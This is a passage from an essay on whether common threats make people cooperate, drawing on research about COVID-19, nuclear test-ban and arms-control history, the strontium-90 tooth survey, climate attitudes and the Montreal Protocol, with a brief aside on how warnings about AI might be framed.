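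Cooperation also depends on whether the threat leaves groups competing for something. Miao, Liu and colleagues found in *Perceived Resource Scarcity Moderates the Effect of a Common Threat* that pandemics and earthquakes increased cooperation between groups when people thought resources were not especially scarce. The cooperation they studied included controlling outbreaks and building public medical systems. In three further studies with 840 people, reported in *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity*, they varied how people understood a crisis. Cooperation between groups rose when people saw the crisis as a threat to safety and fell when they saw it as a threat to resources. The scenarios included air pollution as well as war, so neither effect depended on having an enemy.

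This fits the incentive explanation well. If a flood threatens two villages that share a dyke, each gains when the other repairs its half. If the flood has already ruined the harvest, any grain one village gets leaves less for the other. The danger is the same in both cases, but the villages have a reason to cooperate only in the first.

Fear can also divide people when there is nothing to compete for. *When Fear Breeds Division* (2025) reports that people who felt threatened had more negative attitudes towards those who disagreed with them, and that a loss of personal control helped to explain the link. The researchers found the same pattern when the threat was nuclear contamination, which those on the other side had done nothing to cause.

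### COVID-19 as a test

Gilbert used influenza as an example of a killer that doesn't alarm people because nobody intends it. COVID-19 was also a respiratory disease that nobody intended, although some politicians blamed China. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and workplaces, and hundreds of millions of people stayed at home. That response is hard to reconcile with the claim that people ignore dangers with no agent behind them. But the disease did have two other features that Gilbert thought alarm people, since it was near and spread within weeks.

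Some psychologists hoped that the virus would unite people more widely. Social Science Space's *Common Identity, Humanity, and COVID-19*, which reproduces an extract from the book *Together Apart*, argues that if people define the threat as the virus itself, endangering all of humanity, they may come to see humanity as a single group, and anyone's suffering would become their own. But people could equally define the threat as foreigners who carried the virus or neighbours who broke the rules.

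Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people in several countries grew more trusting of their institutions. *Italian Community Psychology in the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites research by Sibley and colleagues, who found that trust in the government, science and the police rose in New Zealand during the lockdown. But it also cites a study that found lower trust in institutions in Italy by the end of the lockdown there. Trust in institutions also rose during the 2009 influenza pandemic, but people who trusted the authorities did not always follow their advice.

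People who rally behind their government also won't necessarily support outsiders. *Common threats promote patriotism* (2026), whose title states its main finding, reports three studies with 955 people and considers pandemics, pollution and economic crises. Patriotism can help a country organise a lockdown, but it doesn't give people a reason to share medicine with another country.

The early unity did not last everywhere, even within countries. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans came to disagree about how dangerous the virus was, then about masks and closures, and later about vaccines. People believed different reports about the same virus. Closures also hurt restaurant owners more than office workers who could work from home, so some of the disagreement may have reflected different losses and not only party loyalty.

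The distribution of COVID-19 vaccines showed the difference between a threat to safety and a threat to resources. Researchers in many countries shared data on the virus, and most governments joined COVAX, a scheme for distributing vaccines around the world. But wealthy countries had already reserved much of the early supply, some ordering more doses than they had people to vaccinate, and COVAX delivered its doses later than planned. A government that gives away a dose can no longer use it at home, while a laboratory can still use a genetic sequence after publishing it. This pattern matches the findings on scarcity, though it could also arise simply because governments answer to their own voters.

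In *United as one?*, Bukowski, de Lemus and colleagues studied attitudes towards ethnic minorities in four pandemic surveys and experiments with 2,772 people. They distinguished threats to a person's own identity from threats to their group's identity, and according to the paper's title, the two predict cooperation and prejudice differently. This broadly agrees with Weisel and Zultan's finding that people's behaviour depends on who they think is threatened.

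### Did cooperative countries respond better?

Public health experts asked people to make sacrifices, such as weeks of isolation, that would partly protect others. If this was a public goods problem, people in countries where strangers cooperate more readily should have followed this advice more closely. Romano, Spadaro and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Cooperation and Trust Across Societies During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveying 34,526 people in 41 societies between March and May 2020.

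They measured cooperation using results from a prisoner's dilemma that researchers had run in 42 societies before the pandemic. Two strangers each had 10 units of money and chose how many to give the other, who received double. They measured trust using an earlier survey that asked people whether they assumed others had only the best intentions.

| What people reported in 2020 | Did a country's level of cooperation predict it? | Did its level of trust predict it? |
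|---|---|---|
| Willingness to help, donate, protect vulnerable people and make sacrifices | No (p = 0.73) | Not significantly (p = 0.056) |
| Isolating themselves, avoiding public places and washing their hands | No (p = 0.49) | No (p = 0.50) |
| Staying at home | No (p = 0.71) | No (p = 0.44) |

People's responses varied widely between countries, but cooperation and trust did not consistently explain the differences, and they did not predict how strict a government's rules were. Romano and colleagues found similar results in a separate survey of 112,136 people and in samples that represented each country by age and sex. Some responses were weakly related to an alternative measure of trust, which was how much people expected a stranger to give them in the game.

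The result casts doubt on the assumption that staying at home was a sacrifice for strangers. Romano and colleagues suggest that people may have done it to protect themselves, their families and their colleagues, or because of a psychology specialised for avoiding disease. People may not have seen the pandemic as a conflict between their own interest and everyone's. The result does not rule out that the pandemic increased cooperation, because the researchers did not measure the same people before and after it began. The analyses also covered only about 30 countries each, and people may have exaggerated how careful they had been.

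If so, the empty streets of 2020 are evidence that people feared the danger, but weaker evidence that they cooperated. Someone who stays indoors to avoid infection helps others incidentally. He has less reason to stay in if he believes the disease can't harm him because he is young, vaccinated or recently recovered.

### The hypothesis that disease favours help within the group

Infectious disease threatened human ancestors too, and some researchers think it shaped how people treat their own group and others. In *Pathogen Threat and In-group Cooperation*, Imada and Mifune (2021) review this hypothesis, which Fincher and Thornhill developed. The hypothesis starts from the behavioural immune system, a proposed set of psychological mechanisms that detect signs of infection in other people and lead us to avoid them. Because overlooking a sick person could be fatal and avoiding a healthy one loses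 little, the system should react too often. Studies have found that it responds even to harmless features such as birthmarks.

According to Fincher and Thornhill, outsiders posed a special risk because they might carry unfamiliar germs or break local customs that kept disease in check. Sick people also needed others to care for them. Natural selection would therefore have favoured avoiding outsiders and building close ties within the group. This pattern resembles parochial altruism, but it arises from disease and does not require war.

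Imada and Mifune separate the two halves of the hypothesis. Keeping away from outsiders might prevent an infection, but helping groupmates does not, since they are often the people most likely to pass one on. The benefit of helping comes later, when people who fall ill can call on those they have helped. Imada and Mifune therefore expect disease to encourage cooperation mainly among people who think they may already be infected.

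The evidence that the threat of disease makes people avoid outsiders is stronger than the evidence that it increases solidarity within the group. People who worry more about disease tend to have more negative attitudes towards immigrants, and in some experiments reminders of disease made those attitudes more negative. The evidence for solidarity is mixed. Regions with more infectious disease tend to be more collectivist, and in one experiment people who saw disgusting photographs became more inclined to conform. But in four experiments by Makhanova and colleagues, reminders of disease did not make people value loyalty or authority more. When Imada and Mifune wrote their review, no study had directly tested whether the behavioural immune system increases cooperation within the group.

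The threat of disease may not divide people along existing group lines. In one experiment, some White Americans who had been thinking about disease came to treat elderly people of any race as outsiders. People are also more comfortable with potentially infectious contact when they value the other person. A threat can weaken one division, as the sorting experiments found, and create another, here between young and old.

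Romano and colleagues provide indirect evidence on the hypothesis. They expected people in countries with a long history of infectious disease to do less against COVID-19, since some theories hold that such countries cooperate less with strangers. In their estimates, people in those countries instead reported staying at home more. That could reflect stronger avoidance of disease, but these countries may also differ from others in wealth and religion. People also stayed at home more where religion mattered more to them.

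If the hypothesis is right, it complicates Gilbert's argument, because natural selection would have given people a strong response to a danger that has no mind or purpose. An agent would therefore not be a necessary cue. But the response would be to withdraw from strangers, which helps little against a danger that strangers have to tackle together.

### Making a technological danger vivid

People who want action on AI sometimes hope that a frightening demonstration will prompt it. COVID-19 suggests that such a demonstration might change behaviour quickly, since an obvious, immediate danger persuaded people to accept restrictions that few would have imagined a year earlier. But it also suggests that an immediate danger is not enough for broad cooperation. Political parties still divided over the response, and governments competed for vaccines while the disease was killing thousands of people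 a day.

An enemy might not have united people better than COVID-19 did, since the American experiment involved three foreign enemies and made Republicans less willing to learn from Democrats. The pandemic is also only one case. Scarce vaccines, unequal losses and distrust of experts all mattered at once, so we can't tell from it which of them limited cooperation most.

The experiments suggest that the way people learn of a danger matters. A warning about AI from one party could make its opponents suspicious, while the same warning from members of both parties would show each side that the other was worried. People's response also depends greatly on what they think they could lose. Rival companies that see AI as a danger to everyone have a common interest in restraint, but if they see it mainly as a contest for customers and computer chips, a more vivid account of its power may only make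 them compete harder.

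## Nuclear weapons and the enemy who holds them

Unlike COVID-19, a nuclear attack would be an enemy's deliberate act, and it would strike within minutes of the launch. Killing whole cities also offends most people's moral sense, so an attack has at least three of Gilbert's four features. The fourth, imminence, is uncertain because nobody knows when an attack might come. If his cues work as he thinks, nuclear weapons should have alarmed people more than almost any other technology, and for long periods they did. But people could fear the weapons or the rival who held them, and those who feared the rival often wanted more weapons.

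### A rival's bomb as a reason to build more

A country that builds missiles for protection gives its rival a reason to build more, whereas a village that raises its dyke does not make the river rise. Threat-dependent cooperation can therefore make the danger worse, because citizens who pay taxes and accept sacrifices to defend their own side also help build the weapons that frighten the other.

American policy in the 1950s and early 1960s followed this pattern. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue testing to stay ahead of the Soviets. President Eisenhower told Strauss in 1958 that the commission's position would lead only to an endless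 arms race.

Public opinion moved similarly. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, notes that American opposition to nuclear testing fell when tension with Moscow rose and surged when it eased. People were therefore least willing to restrain the weapons when war probably seemed most likely, as one would expect if an enemy redirects fear from a technology to its owner. However, incentives could produce the same pattern, since falling behind a rival is more dangerous when relations are bad.

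A pause in testing broke down under this rivalry. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. All three hurried through more tests that autumn before the pause began. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists the problems in the talks on a permanent ban: doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

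### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

The campaign against nuclear testing drew on a fear of fallout, which had little to do with the Russians. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected 8. The explosion spread dangerous fallout over about 5,000 square miles and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, was turning up in American wheat and milk.

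Strontium behaves much like calcium in the body. Cows that graze on contaminated pasture pass it into their milk, and children who drink the milk build it into their teeth and bones. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, explains that the crown of a tooth hardly changes once it has formed, so it reflects what the child was eating at the time. Among bottle-fed children, the concentration in an incisor was about 0.63 times the concentration in the milk, so anyone who measured the tooth years later could work out how contaminated the milk had been.

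In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed collecting milk teeth to monitor this contamination. Within months, a citizens' committee in St. Louis, which included scientists from Washington University, began to do so. Mangano (2011), in *Incisors in the heartland*, reports that volunteers collected more than 300,000 teeth by 1970 and gave the children badges that said "I Gave My Tooth to Science". *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, a paper in *Science*, analysed 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960 and found that they accurately showed how much strontium-90 was in children's bones. Rosenthal's measurements for St. Louis children show the rise:

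| When the child was born | Strontium-90 in milk teeth (picocuries per gram of calcium) |
|---|---|
| Before 1950 | Negligible |
| 1952 to 1954 | 0.45 |
| 1956 | 2.19 |
| 1957 | 2.79 |
| 1958 | 3.46 |
| Late 1963 and early 1964 | 10.6 |

Popular accounts give very different figures for the increase in strontium-90 in children's teeth. Mangano says that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much as those born in 1950. Washington University's Becker Medical Library gives a hundredfold rise for children born between 1945 and 1965, while according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the survey announced a thirtyfold rise in 1963. The level before the tests was so close to zero that the multiple depends heavily on the years compared. Mangano's figure cannot have influenced the test ban treaty of 1963, because children born that year would not begin to lose their milk teeth until they were about six.

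Fallout is a poor match for Gilbert's list. It was invisible, it built up gradually, and any cancer it caused would appear years later. No enemy aimed it at anyone, and much of it came from the Americans' own government. Yet it alarmed Americans enough to support a large protest movement. It did offend people's moral sense, because it reached children through their milk, and the teeth gave parents something tangible. This suggests that measurement and a sympathetic victim can make people notice a slow danger with no enemy behind it.

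### What produced the test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. According to Becker Medical Library, early results from the tooth survey and a government study of birth weights and childhood cancer helped persuade President Kennedy to negotiate. History News Network reports that his science adviser received information on the survey, and that Kennedy spoke of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood" when he announced the agreement. The physician Eric Reiss also presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

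That is good evidence that the teeth helped leaders argue for the treaty, but weaker evidence that they caused it. History News Network itself notes that Kennedy was already seeking one. Missouri Encyclopedia suggests the survey probably also contributed to Eisenhower's decision to suspend testing, but he announced his conditional halt on 22 August 1958, before the survey began. An essay in The New York Review of Books doubts that public opinion alone would have produced the treaty. It argues that constant predictions of doom bore people, whereas everyone is nervous about going to the doctor.

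The timing supports these doubts. By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the pause in testing, yet a treaty took almost four more years. The main obstacle was verification. In 1958 Western and Soviet scientists agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Soon afterwards, US Air Force analysts concluded that many more earthquakes resembled underground explosions than the scientists had thought. Their estimate was wrong, but so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Meanwhile, the Americans demanded more inspections to tell earthquakes from explosions.

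Negotiators then argued over the number of inspections. The United States first wanted about 20 a year, later 8 to 10, and Kennedy would have considered 5 or 6. The Soviet Union offered no more than 3. McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought the risk of some undetected cheating was smaller than the risk of having no treaty. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Both governments might have been safer with a complete ban, but they didn't trust each other enough to agree on its terms.

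A ban that left out underground tests avoided the problem, since each side could detect the other's larger atmospheric tests from a distance. The United States had suggested one in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. By then, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to war and made both leaders more interested in an agreement. Secret messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June had improved relations. Both governments also had another rival to consider in China, which was close to testing a bomb.

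Burr and Montford describe China as a central reason for Kennedy's interest in a ban. His advisers hoped that a treaty would pressure Beijing or at least isolate it, and they even considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev ignored hints about such action, but Kennedy's negotiator believed that Khrushchev also wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. The Soviets also feared that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons. The first major agreement between the Cold War enemies was therefore partly an agreement against third parties, like the alliances between villages that Grueter describes.

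The JFK Library's *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* summarises the reasons Kennedy gave the public for the treaty: a stronger national defence, less fallout, lower tension and fewer countries with the bomb. This mix makes it hard to call any one motive decisive. Fear of fallout helped create demand for a treaty, the Cuban missile crisis made leaders more willing to compromise, and the limits of verification determined what they could ban.

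The treaty was much narrower than campaigners had wanted. President Kennedy opened his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) by recalling that both sides could destroy humanity several times over, but the treaty did not remove a single weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the US armed forces, approved it only after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and monitoring. The Senate then ratified it by 80 to 19. The United States moved its tests underground and carried out more in the next five years than in the previous five. According to the National Security Archive (2013), American and Soviet underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas that crossed borders, but both governments escaped public criticism over possible breaches of the treaty. France and China never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and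 both countries tested in the atmosphere for years after the treaty.

### Agreements after the public lost interest

The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conferences had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 came to one. Yet both superpowers continued to develop and deploy new weapons, including missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target.

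The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton attributed such indifference to "psychic numbing", in which people deaden their feelings because the prospect of annihilation is unbearable. Boyer finds this suggestive but incomplete. The possibility of annihilation existed throughout, so numbing alone cannot explain why Americans were active in one decade and passive in the next. He proposes several more specific causes:

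- **Treaties gave an impression of progress.** Relations with Moscow had also improved, so people had some reason to think war less likely.
- **The danger became less immediate.** Tests went underground, civil-defence drills became less prominent, and television had little to show.
- **Nuclear power offered a hopeful image of the atom.** Officials promised cheap energy and medical advances.
- **Strategy became a subject for specialists.** Ordinary citizens could hardly follow the arguments, which experts conducted partly in secret.

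People stopped noticing nuclear weapons when fallout no longer appeared in the news, even though the weapons remained, and this loss of immediacy supports Gilbert. Vivid reminders could bring the fear back, at least for a while. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the students became more opposed to nuclear war. But the sociologists tested them straight after the film, and Boyer wonders whether the effect lasted any longer than the caution of drivers who have just passed an accident.

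Governments nevertheless signed some of their most important agreements during this quiet period. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and countries with them promised to pursue disarmament. A separate National Security Archive briefing shows that US officials had seen a test ban as a way to slow the spread of the bomb from the start. Leaders' interests explain the 1968 treaty better than public fear does. The superpowers wanted few other countries to have the bomb, and a country without it benefited if its neighbours also stayed without it. International inspections of civilian nuclear plants made the promises easier to believe.

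Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries lacked the means to build a bomb or relied on an ally's weapons. The treaty also failed to bind several of the countries that most wanted a bomb, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Even so, governments worked together to limit a technological danger when few citizens were thinking about it, so public alarm was not necessary for their cooperation.

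### The freeze, *The Day After* and the 1987 treaty

Public fear returned around 1980, as relations between the superpowers worsened and both prepared to deploy new missiles in Europe. The American freeze movement asked the two governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution the following year. Protest grew as tension rose, the reverse of what Boyer found for the 1950s. One possible reason is that a freeze would apply equally to both sides, so people could support it without wanting their own country to fall behind.

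In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. It made an abstract danger concrete by showing burned towns and families dying of radiation sickness. Surveys around the broadcast generally found that the film made people think and worry more about nuclear war but hardly changed their views on arms policy. President Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but that does not show that it changed his policy. Also in November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, though historians disagree about how close it came to causing a war.

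Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections of the kind Khrushchev had refused, so each side could watch the other dismantle its weapons. Some historians credit Reagan's military build-up with pressuring the Soviets into agreeing. Others emphasise Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending and his belief that neither country could be safe at the other's expense. Others argue that peace movements made disarmament politically attractive. The treaty came four years after the film, when the freeze campaign had already faded, so fear alone cannot explain its timing.

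### Reagan's alien invaders

Reagan believed in the common-enemy effect. In a September 1987 speech to the United Nations, which Grueter quotes, he said he sometimes thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the Earth. He then suggested that war was already such an alien force, in an attempt to present a shared danger as an enemy.

Reagan had raised the idea with the Soviets two years earlier, at the Geneva summit of November 1985. According to the American record of a dinner there, he said that an alien attack would unite all the peoples of the world. Soon afterwards he told pupils at a Maryland school that he had made the point to Gorbachev in private. Gorbachev confirmed in a 1987 speech that Reagan had raised it, adding that it was too early to worry about such an invasion. The popular version, in which Gorbachev promised to help, comes from Gorbachev's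 recollection many years later.

The exchange is good evidence that Reagan held this belief, but not that it was correct. The two men reached their agreement without an alien invasion, by trading reductions that each could verify. The aliens in his example would also have been a third party to fight, as China was for Kennedy's advisers, but the danger the two leaders had to reduce came from their own arsenals.

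### Arms control in 2025 and 2026

Much of what these leaders built no longer exists. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, an argument from rivals' behaviour much like the one made in the 1950s. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

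The public seems less worried than the experts. In 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic warning of catastrophe, to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. An opinion column on the news site Common Dreams says that nuclear war was the public's top concern in 1985 but is missing from this year's list of top concerns, although almost half of Americans think one is likely within ten years. The column does not identify its polls, and lists of top concerns depend on how pollsters ask the question. If the figures are right, many Americans expect a nuclear war but do not treat it as a pressing problem, even though an enemy holds the weapons.

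## Climate change and the ozone layer

Ozone depletion and climate change are both unintended side effects of useful products: refrigerants and spray cans in the first case, mainly coal, oil and gas in the second. The gases are invisible and do their damage gradually, all over the world. Neither danger has an enemy behind it, and at first sight neither has the other features on Gilbert's list. Yet governments agreed to control the chemicals that destroy ozone 13 years after scientists first warned about them, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the agreement. In 1992 governments also promised to prevent dangerous climate change, but greenhouse gas emissions are far higher now than they were then.

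The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), points out other similarities between the two problems. Both kinds of gas stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, no country can solve either one alone, rich countries caused most of the damage, and future generations will probably suffer more than people alive now. If a lack of trigger cues prevents cooperation on climate change, it should also have prevented cooperation on ozone.

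### Does climate change seem distant?

Gilbert told NPR that if climate change were an Iranian plot, Americans would be dropping nuclear bombs. According to the Center for Global Development's *Battling Our Brains* (2008), he said in a lecture that scientists lament how fast warming is happening, but "it's not happening nearly fast enough" to alarm people.

Psychologists have studied a similar idea called psychological distance, the sense that something is remote from oneself. An event can seem remote because it is far in the future, happens in another country, affects other kinds of people or may never happen. According to construal level theory, people picture remote things abstractly and near things in concrete detail. For example, they might think of a flood in another country in 2080 as a statistic, but picture water in the kitchen if a flood is expected next week. Many campaigners conclude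 that people would do more about climate change if it felt closer.

The theory does not quite support that conclusion. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that closeness should change how people make decisions, not how willing they are to act. When judging the risks, participants in its two experiments relied more on their scepticism if they focused on distant effects and more on their fear if they focused on nearby ones.

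*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) poses a broader challenge. It reviews opinion polls, studies of the link between distance and action, and experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer. According to EP Groningen, a research group at the researchers' university, the review looked for four signs of distance: whether people think climate change is happening now, think it affects where they live, expect to suffer from it, and have already experienced it.

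Most people see climate change as close. Reynolds (2024) reports in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* that in 12 of the 27 polls, consistent majorities thought it had already begun or would begin within a few years, both in their country and in their own area. In one poll, 98 per cent of Chinese, 82 per cent of European and 76 per cent of American respondents said it was affecting their everyday lives. In 1997, almost half of Americans already thought climate change was under way, according to the psychologist Ben Newell's article *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (UNSW, 2023).

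Poll answers depend heavily on the question asked. In a British poll, only 21 per cent said climate change had already affected them significantly. In two large polls covering 121 countries, 41 per cent called it a very serious problem for their own country. Gilbert could also reply that people who notice a danger don't always fear it.

The studies of action are harder for him to answer, because they test whether people who see the danger as close do more about it. Some found that they do, others found no relationship, and a few found the opposite. In those few, people who expected severe consequences for society but mild ones for themselves strongly supported climate policies, particularly when they thought developing countries would suffer. This resembles Weisel and Zultan's finding that people help more when a threat is aimed at their group than at them personally, although many of the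 people at risk here were foreigners.

Experiments gave little support to the campaigners. In some, people watched a video about the effects of climate change either nearby or far away, and those who saw the nearby version were no more willing to change their behaviour. Van Valkengoed and colleagues conclude that reducing psychological distance does not reliably increase action.

Later research is more favourable to the idea. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 ways of influencing people among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (2025) reports that making climate change feel closer did most to convince people that it threatens society. Helping people feel connected to later generations, which reduces a different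 kind of distance, did most to increase their support for climate policies. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, found that reducing psychological distance also made people more motivated to exert effort against climate change.

The newer results need not contradict the review, since a very large experiment can detect an effect that smaller ones miss. But even the best of 11 methods may have only a small effect, and people can believe in a threat or support a policy without sacrificing anything. Seeing climate change as distant may make some people less likely to act, but it is unlikely to be the main obstacle when so many people think climate change already affects them.

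### After fires and floods

Extreme weather makes the effects of a gradual danger sudden and visible, so on Gilbert's account it should rouse people. It may have done so in Australia, where the share of people who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24 per cent in 2018 to 42 per cent in 2022. Newell thinks the bushfires of 2019 and 2020 were almost certainly part of the reason.

But living through a disaster is not enough if people don't connect it with the climate. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (2026) measured how much attention Democrats and Republicans paid to carbon emissions compared with financial information. People exposed to more extreme weather did not pay significantly more attention to emissions. People who blamed such weather on climate change did, and so did Democrats. The difference between the parties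 was larger among people who blamed climate change more strongly, so agreeing about the cause of the weather did not bring the two sides together.

Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, found a similar link in many countries between blaming climate change for extreme weather and supporting climate policies. The link could run in either direction, because people who already want such policies may be quicker to blame climate change for a storm. People can see who is responsible for an invasion, but they need an explanation to connect a flood to carbon dioxide, and they often get that explanation from their political party.

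### Willing to contribute, but doubtful about others

The Global Climate Change Survey, part of the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022, provides the most extensive evidence on what people say they would sacrifice. Interviewers asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, and another 6 per cent said they would give less. Eighty-six per cent thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

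Most people were willing to give the 1 per cent in 114 of the countries, but the share varied from country to country, from 30 to 93 per cent. It averaged 77 per cent in the warmest fifth of countries and 64 per cent in the coldest, perhaps because people in hot countries have already felt more of the damage. It averaged 78 per cent in the poorest fifth and 62 per cent in the richest. Rich countries usually emit more, so their people may expect to give up more. These differences are what one would expect if nearby danger moves people to contribute and higher costs put them off.

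People can tell an interviewer that they would give money without having to give it, so the researchers tested the question on a sample of Americans. Those who said they would give 1 per cent of their income donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. The answers seem to reflect a real difference between people, but they don't show that 69 per cent would accept an actual tax of that size. In 2018 the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protest.

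The interviewers also asked people to guess how many of 100 others in their country would give 1 per cent of their income. The average guess was 43, which is 26 below the true figure, and people underestimated their compatriots' willingness in all 125 countries. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. According to Grist, van Valkengoed suggests that the myth of psychological distance may contribute to it, because people who keep hearing that the public sees climate change as remote may conclude that nobody else cares.

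Such mistakes matter because many people cooperate only if they expect others to. Respondents were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing to pay for each additional percentage point of other people they thought were willing. If the belief caused the willingness, fully correcting the 26-point error would raise the share of willing people by about 12 points. That estimate is probably too high, since people who don't want to pay may also prefer to think that nobody else wants to.

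Some people would do their share if they trusted others to do theirs. Their doubt is a different obstacle from a lack of alarm or free riding, and it can persist even when most people are concerned about the danger.

### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were originally a safer replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and, above all, as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light from the Sun, and scientists had estimated in 1971 that a 1 per cent loss would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

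American consumers reacted at once. They cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, even though an executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told senators that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". In 1978 the US government banned CFCs from all but essential sprays. Sunstein argues that consumers responded because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is hardly a sacrifice.

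Most European governments rejected similar controls, and their citizens took little interest. Britain earned foreign currency from exporting CFCs, and one of the largest producers, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), had great influence on the British government. When the United States began to press for international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to ban CFCs in sprays. It had already done so, and the proposal would have cost Americans almost nothing. European officials accused the Americans of scaremongering.

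In 1985, scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had declined by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. The depleted region, which soon became known as the ozone hole, had grown to the size of the United States. A major scientific assessment in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause large losses of ozone. DuPont, which had made progress with substitutes, endorsed an international limit that year. In 1987, the US Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action, and more than 60 countries met in Montreal that September.

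The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. In the Montreal Protocol, governments compromised on halving CFCs by 1998. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before making cuts, and a fund that began with $400 million helped them pay for the change. In 1990, governments agreed to eliminate several CFCs by 2000.

The agreement has worked. Countries have phased out more than 99 per cent of the substances it controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). Ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025).

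The size of the ozone hole varies a lot from year to year. On 16 September 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026) reported that the hole had been well below its earlier average size for two years in a row. Two days later, that year's hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres. Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing* (2026) explains that it became the largest in a decade because an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of wind around Antarctica, prolonged the loss of ozone. Even so, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes an estimate that the hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak. Scientists still expect the hole to close by the 2070s.

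### What each treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein argues that the ozone and climate treaties fared differently mainly because of what American officials thought their country would gain from each. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries, but not China or India, to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States had led the campaign for the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, but refused to ratify Kyoto.

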